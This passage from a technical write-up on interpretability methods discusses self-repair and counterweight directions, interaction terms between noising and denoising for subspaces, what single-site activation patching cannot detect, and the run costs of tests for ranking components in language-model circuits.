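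Part of the effect doesn't depend on any other head or MLP. Replacing a head's output often reduces the norm of the final state, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They were fairly optimistic about finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after a large reduction in their measured effect. Components near a cutoff are at greater risk of being missed, and their order in the ranking is also the most easily changed.

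Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a simple form after all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the total effect. They then set these core neurons to a series of values between those for a true statement and those for a matching false one. If $\lambda$ is 1 at the clean value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the swapped value, the contribution of a later direction $r$ was close to

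$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they oppose the core in normal use and oppose it less as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call these directions counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted two held-out values well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model, whereas a backup that stayed idle until the core failed would give a flat line and then a jump.

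The ratio of 52 to 16 is not representative, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that write words related to truth or falsity and studied one task at one token position. But their units are single neurons and singular vectors, so this is the closest evidence about subspaces. They also found that when a model had two core neurons, slightly weakening both could change the later directions by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each one alone.

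A counterweight and a true backup affect a ranking differently. Suppose a subspace adds $x$ to the output and a later component, the counterweight, always subtracts $0.7x$. Noising and denoising both give $0.3x$, so the interaction is zero and the two rankings agree, although the subspace's direct effect is $x$. Path patching reveals this partial cancellation, but the four-run formula does not. A backup that acts only when the first component fails makes noising and denoising give different results, as in the maximum example. A counterweight makes them differ only if its response depends on the context, as head 10.7's seems to depend on whether "Mary" is in the prompt.

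### The same algebra for a subspace

The four-run formula applies to a subspace without approximation. Split the clean and corrupted states at a site into the part inside the subspace, $s = PP^\top h$, and everything else, $r$. Here $r$ holds the perpendicular part of that state and the states at all other positions in the same layer. Later layers read nothing but these, so the output is a function $F(s, r)$ and

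$$I_P = F(s_{\text{clean}}, r_{\text{clean}}) - F(s_{\text{corr}}, r_{\text{clean}}) - F(s_{\text{clean}}, r_{\text{corr}}) + F(s_{\text{corr}}, r_{\text{corr}})$$

The curvature bound also applies here, with $\delta_s = PP^\top\Delta$ and $\delta_r$ equal to all the other changes in that layer. Adding the effects of perpendicular subspaces omits this interaction, which consists of second-order and higher-order terms.

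Two consequences matter for ranking. The first is that small subspaces are not safer. Shrinking a subspace shortens $\delta_s$, but this reduces its effect and its interaction together, so the ratio between them need not improve. The second is that noising a subspace and denoising everything else at that layer produce the same run, since both combine $s_{\text{corr}}$ with $r_{\text{clean}}$. Hence

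$$\text{noising effect of } s + \text{denoising effect of } r = T$$

A subspace can have a large noising effect simply because the rest of the layer cannot restore the answer without it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured heads and a few MLPs, so it is unknown whether noising and denoising would rank the subspaces of a partition as differently as they rank heads. Huang and Hahn's five tests, for example, measure only the drop from the clean output. Published numbers are enough to calculate the interaction for one subspace, the concept subspace that Tang, Jiang and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. Patching it alone closed 78.8% of the accuracy gap, patching the rest of the state alone closed none of it, and patching both closed 98.1%. The interaction is therefore 19.3 percentage points, though some of it could be an artefact of using accuracy as the metric.

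Interactions between subspaces could be smaller than those between heads when several heads write the same signal. The four S-Inhibition heads all write the position signal, so patching a subspace that contains it changes all four contributions together and removes redundancy among those heads from the measurement. But interactions could be larger when two subspaces affect the same head's attention, because their effects combine in the softmax, which is strongly nonlinear. Later heads can also compensate for a patched subspace, just as they do for a patched head.

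### What one patch at a time cannot distinguish

Separate patches can also leave an interaction between two sites completely undetermined. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a site $A$ that feeds a later site $B$. Suppose $B$ normally equals $A$ and both are 1 in the clean run. Now add the term

$$(A - 1)(B - A)$$

to any hypothesis about the output. Patching $A$ makes $B$ follow it, so the second factor is zero. Patching $B$ leaves $A$ at 1, so the first factor is zero. No experiment that patches one site at a time can detect this term, although it equals −1 if a researcher sets $A$ to 0 and holds $B$ at 1.

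The number of such terms grows quickly. A cubic formula in two variables has ten coefficients, and if the connection between the sites is linear, single patches determine only seven combinations of them. With five sites, single patches determine 16 combinations of 56 coefficients. Real connections are not exactly linear, and in 185 runs on three language models, Kadu and colleagues found no cubic term that single patches missed completely. But in 171 runs, the interaction they predicted from the connection was more than ten times easier to see when they patched both sites together.

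Their remedy is a four-point contrast. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the output when $A$ is set to $u$ and $B$ to $v$, with 0 meaning the clean value:

$$C = \big[Y(0, 0) - Y(0, v)\big] - \big[Y(u, 0) - Y(u, v)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing $B$ while $A$ is clean, and the second is the effect of the same change once $A$ is set to $u$. If $C$ is zero, the two are equal. Single patches normally don't give $Y(u, v)$ or $Y(u, 0)$, because patching $A$ alone lets $B$ change too. The contrast therefore requires two extra runs for each pair of values.

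Kadu and colleagues measured it between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers in GPT-2 small. In the median experiment, the contrast was 2.62% of the typical effect of changing the Name Mover alone. The largest contrast in each experiment had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small contrasts in all eight sentence templates. A comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

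This small value doesn't contradict the interactions of one or two logits in the same circuit, because the two experiments measure different things. S-Inhibition heads act by changing where the Name Movers attend, and so what they write. Kadu and colleagues fixed the Name Mover's output in all four runs, so the S-Inhibition head could not act through it. This is like fixing the value of $ab$ in the product example and then changing $a$. The output no longer responds, however strongly $a$ and $b$ interact. The experiment does show that the layers after the Name Mover combine the two heads' outputs almost additively. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, by contrast, let the Name Movers recompute when they noised an S-Inhibition head. Their interaction term also compares a head with the entire rest of the model, on two quite different prompts.

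### Tests and their costs

Ranking 12 subspaces by noising on 500 prompt pairs takes 6,000 patched runs. Further tests add the following:

| Test | Extra runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the sum of all effects with the whole-state effect | 500 | Interactions that cancel |
| Patch the top three together | 500 | Subspaces outside the top three |
| Denoise each subspace | 6,000 | Which subspaces interact |
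| Patch the top three, then re-rank the other nine | 5,000 | Redundancy that does not involve the top three |
| Patch every pair | 33,000 | Interactions among three or more |
| Patch every combination | About 2 million | Nothing within this partition |

The first test applies only to a full partition, and it requires no extra computation when the whole-state effect is known to equal $T$. In the product example, comparing 2.5 with 1.5 shows that the effects are not shares of a whole.

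Denoising is usually the best next step, since the clean and corrupted outputs are already available and each extra run measures how one subspace interacts with everything else. A subspace that ranks high under either noising or denoising is worth keeping as a candidate. Averaging the two effects would be a mistake when the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, because it would mix up heads that write the answer with heads that only influence other heads.

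Patching the leading subspaces together shows whether their effects add. A joint effect well below the sum of their separate effects points to a chain, and one well above it points to redundancy or conditional harm. If the subspaces share directions, the researcher must first build one set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans all of them, so that no part of $\Delta$ counts twice. If they lie in different layers, the later patch has to set its component to the stored corrupted value, because the earlier patch has changed the state at that layer.

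*Conditional Co-Ablation* re-ranks heads after a joint patch. It removes a known set of heads and scores every other head by how much its effect grows. It found the eight documented backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an AUC of 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not on the amount of damage. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit, where the scores agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

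Re-ranking has to start from at least one member of the redundant group. With $\max(a, b) + 0.5c$, noising ranks $c$ first, but patching $c$ gives no information about $a$ or $b$. Denoising identifies $a$ and $b$ immediately, and noising them together then confirms that they are redundant.

Random combinations are a poor substitute for this kind of search. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by removing the same heads from it and from the full model, then comparing the outputs. The outputs were similar when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which added heads to the removed set one at a time to maximize the difference, found sets for which the outputs differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of those sets mixed heads from several classes, so knowing each head's role would not have suggested them.
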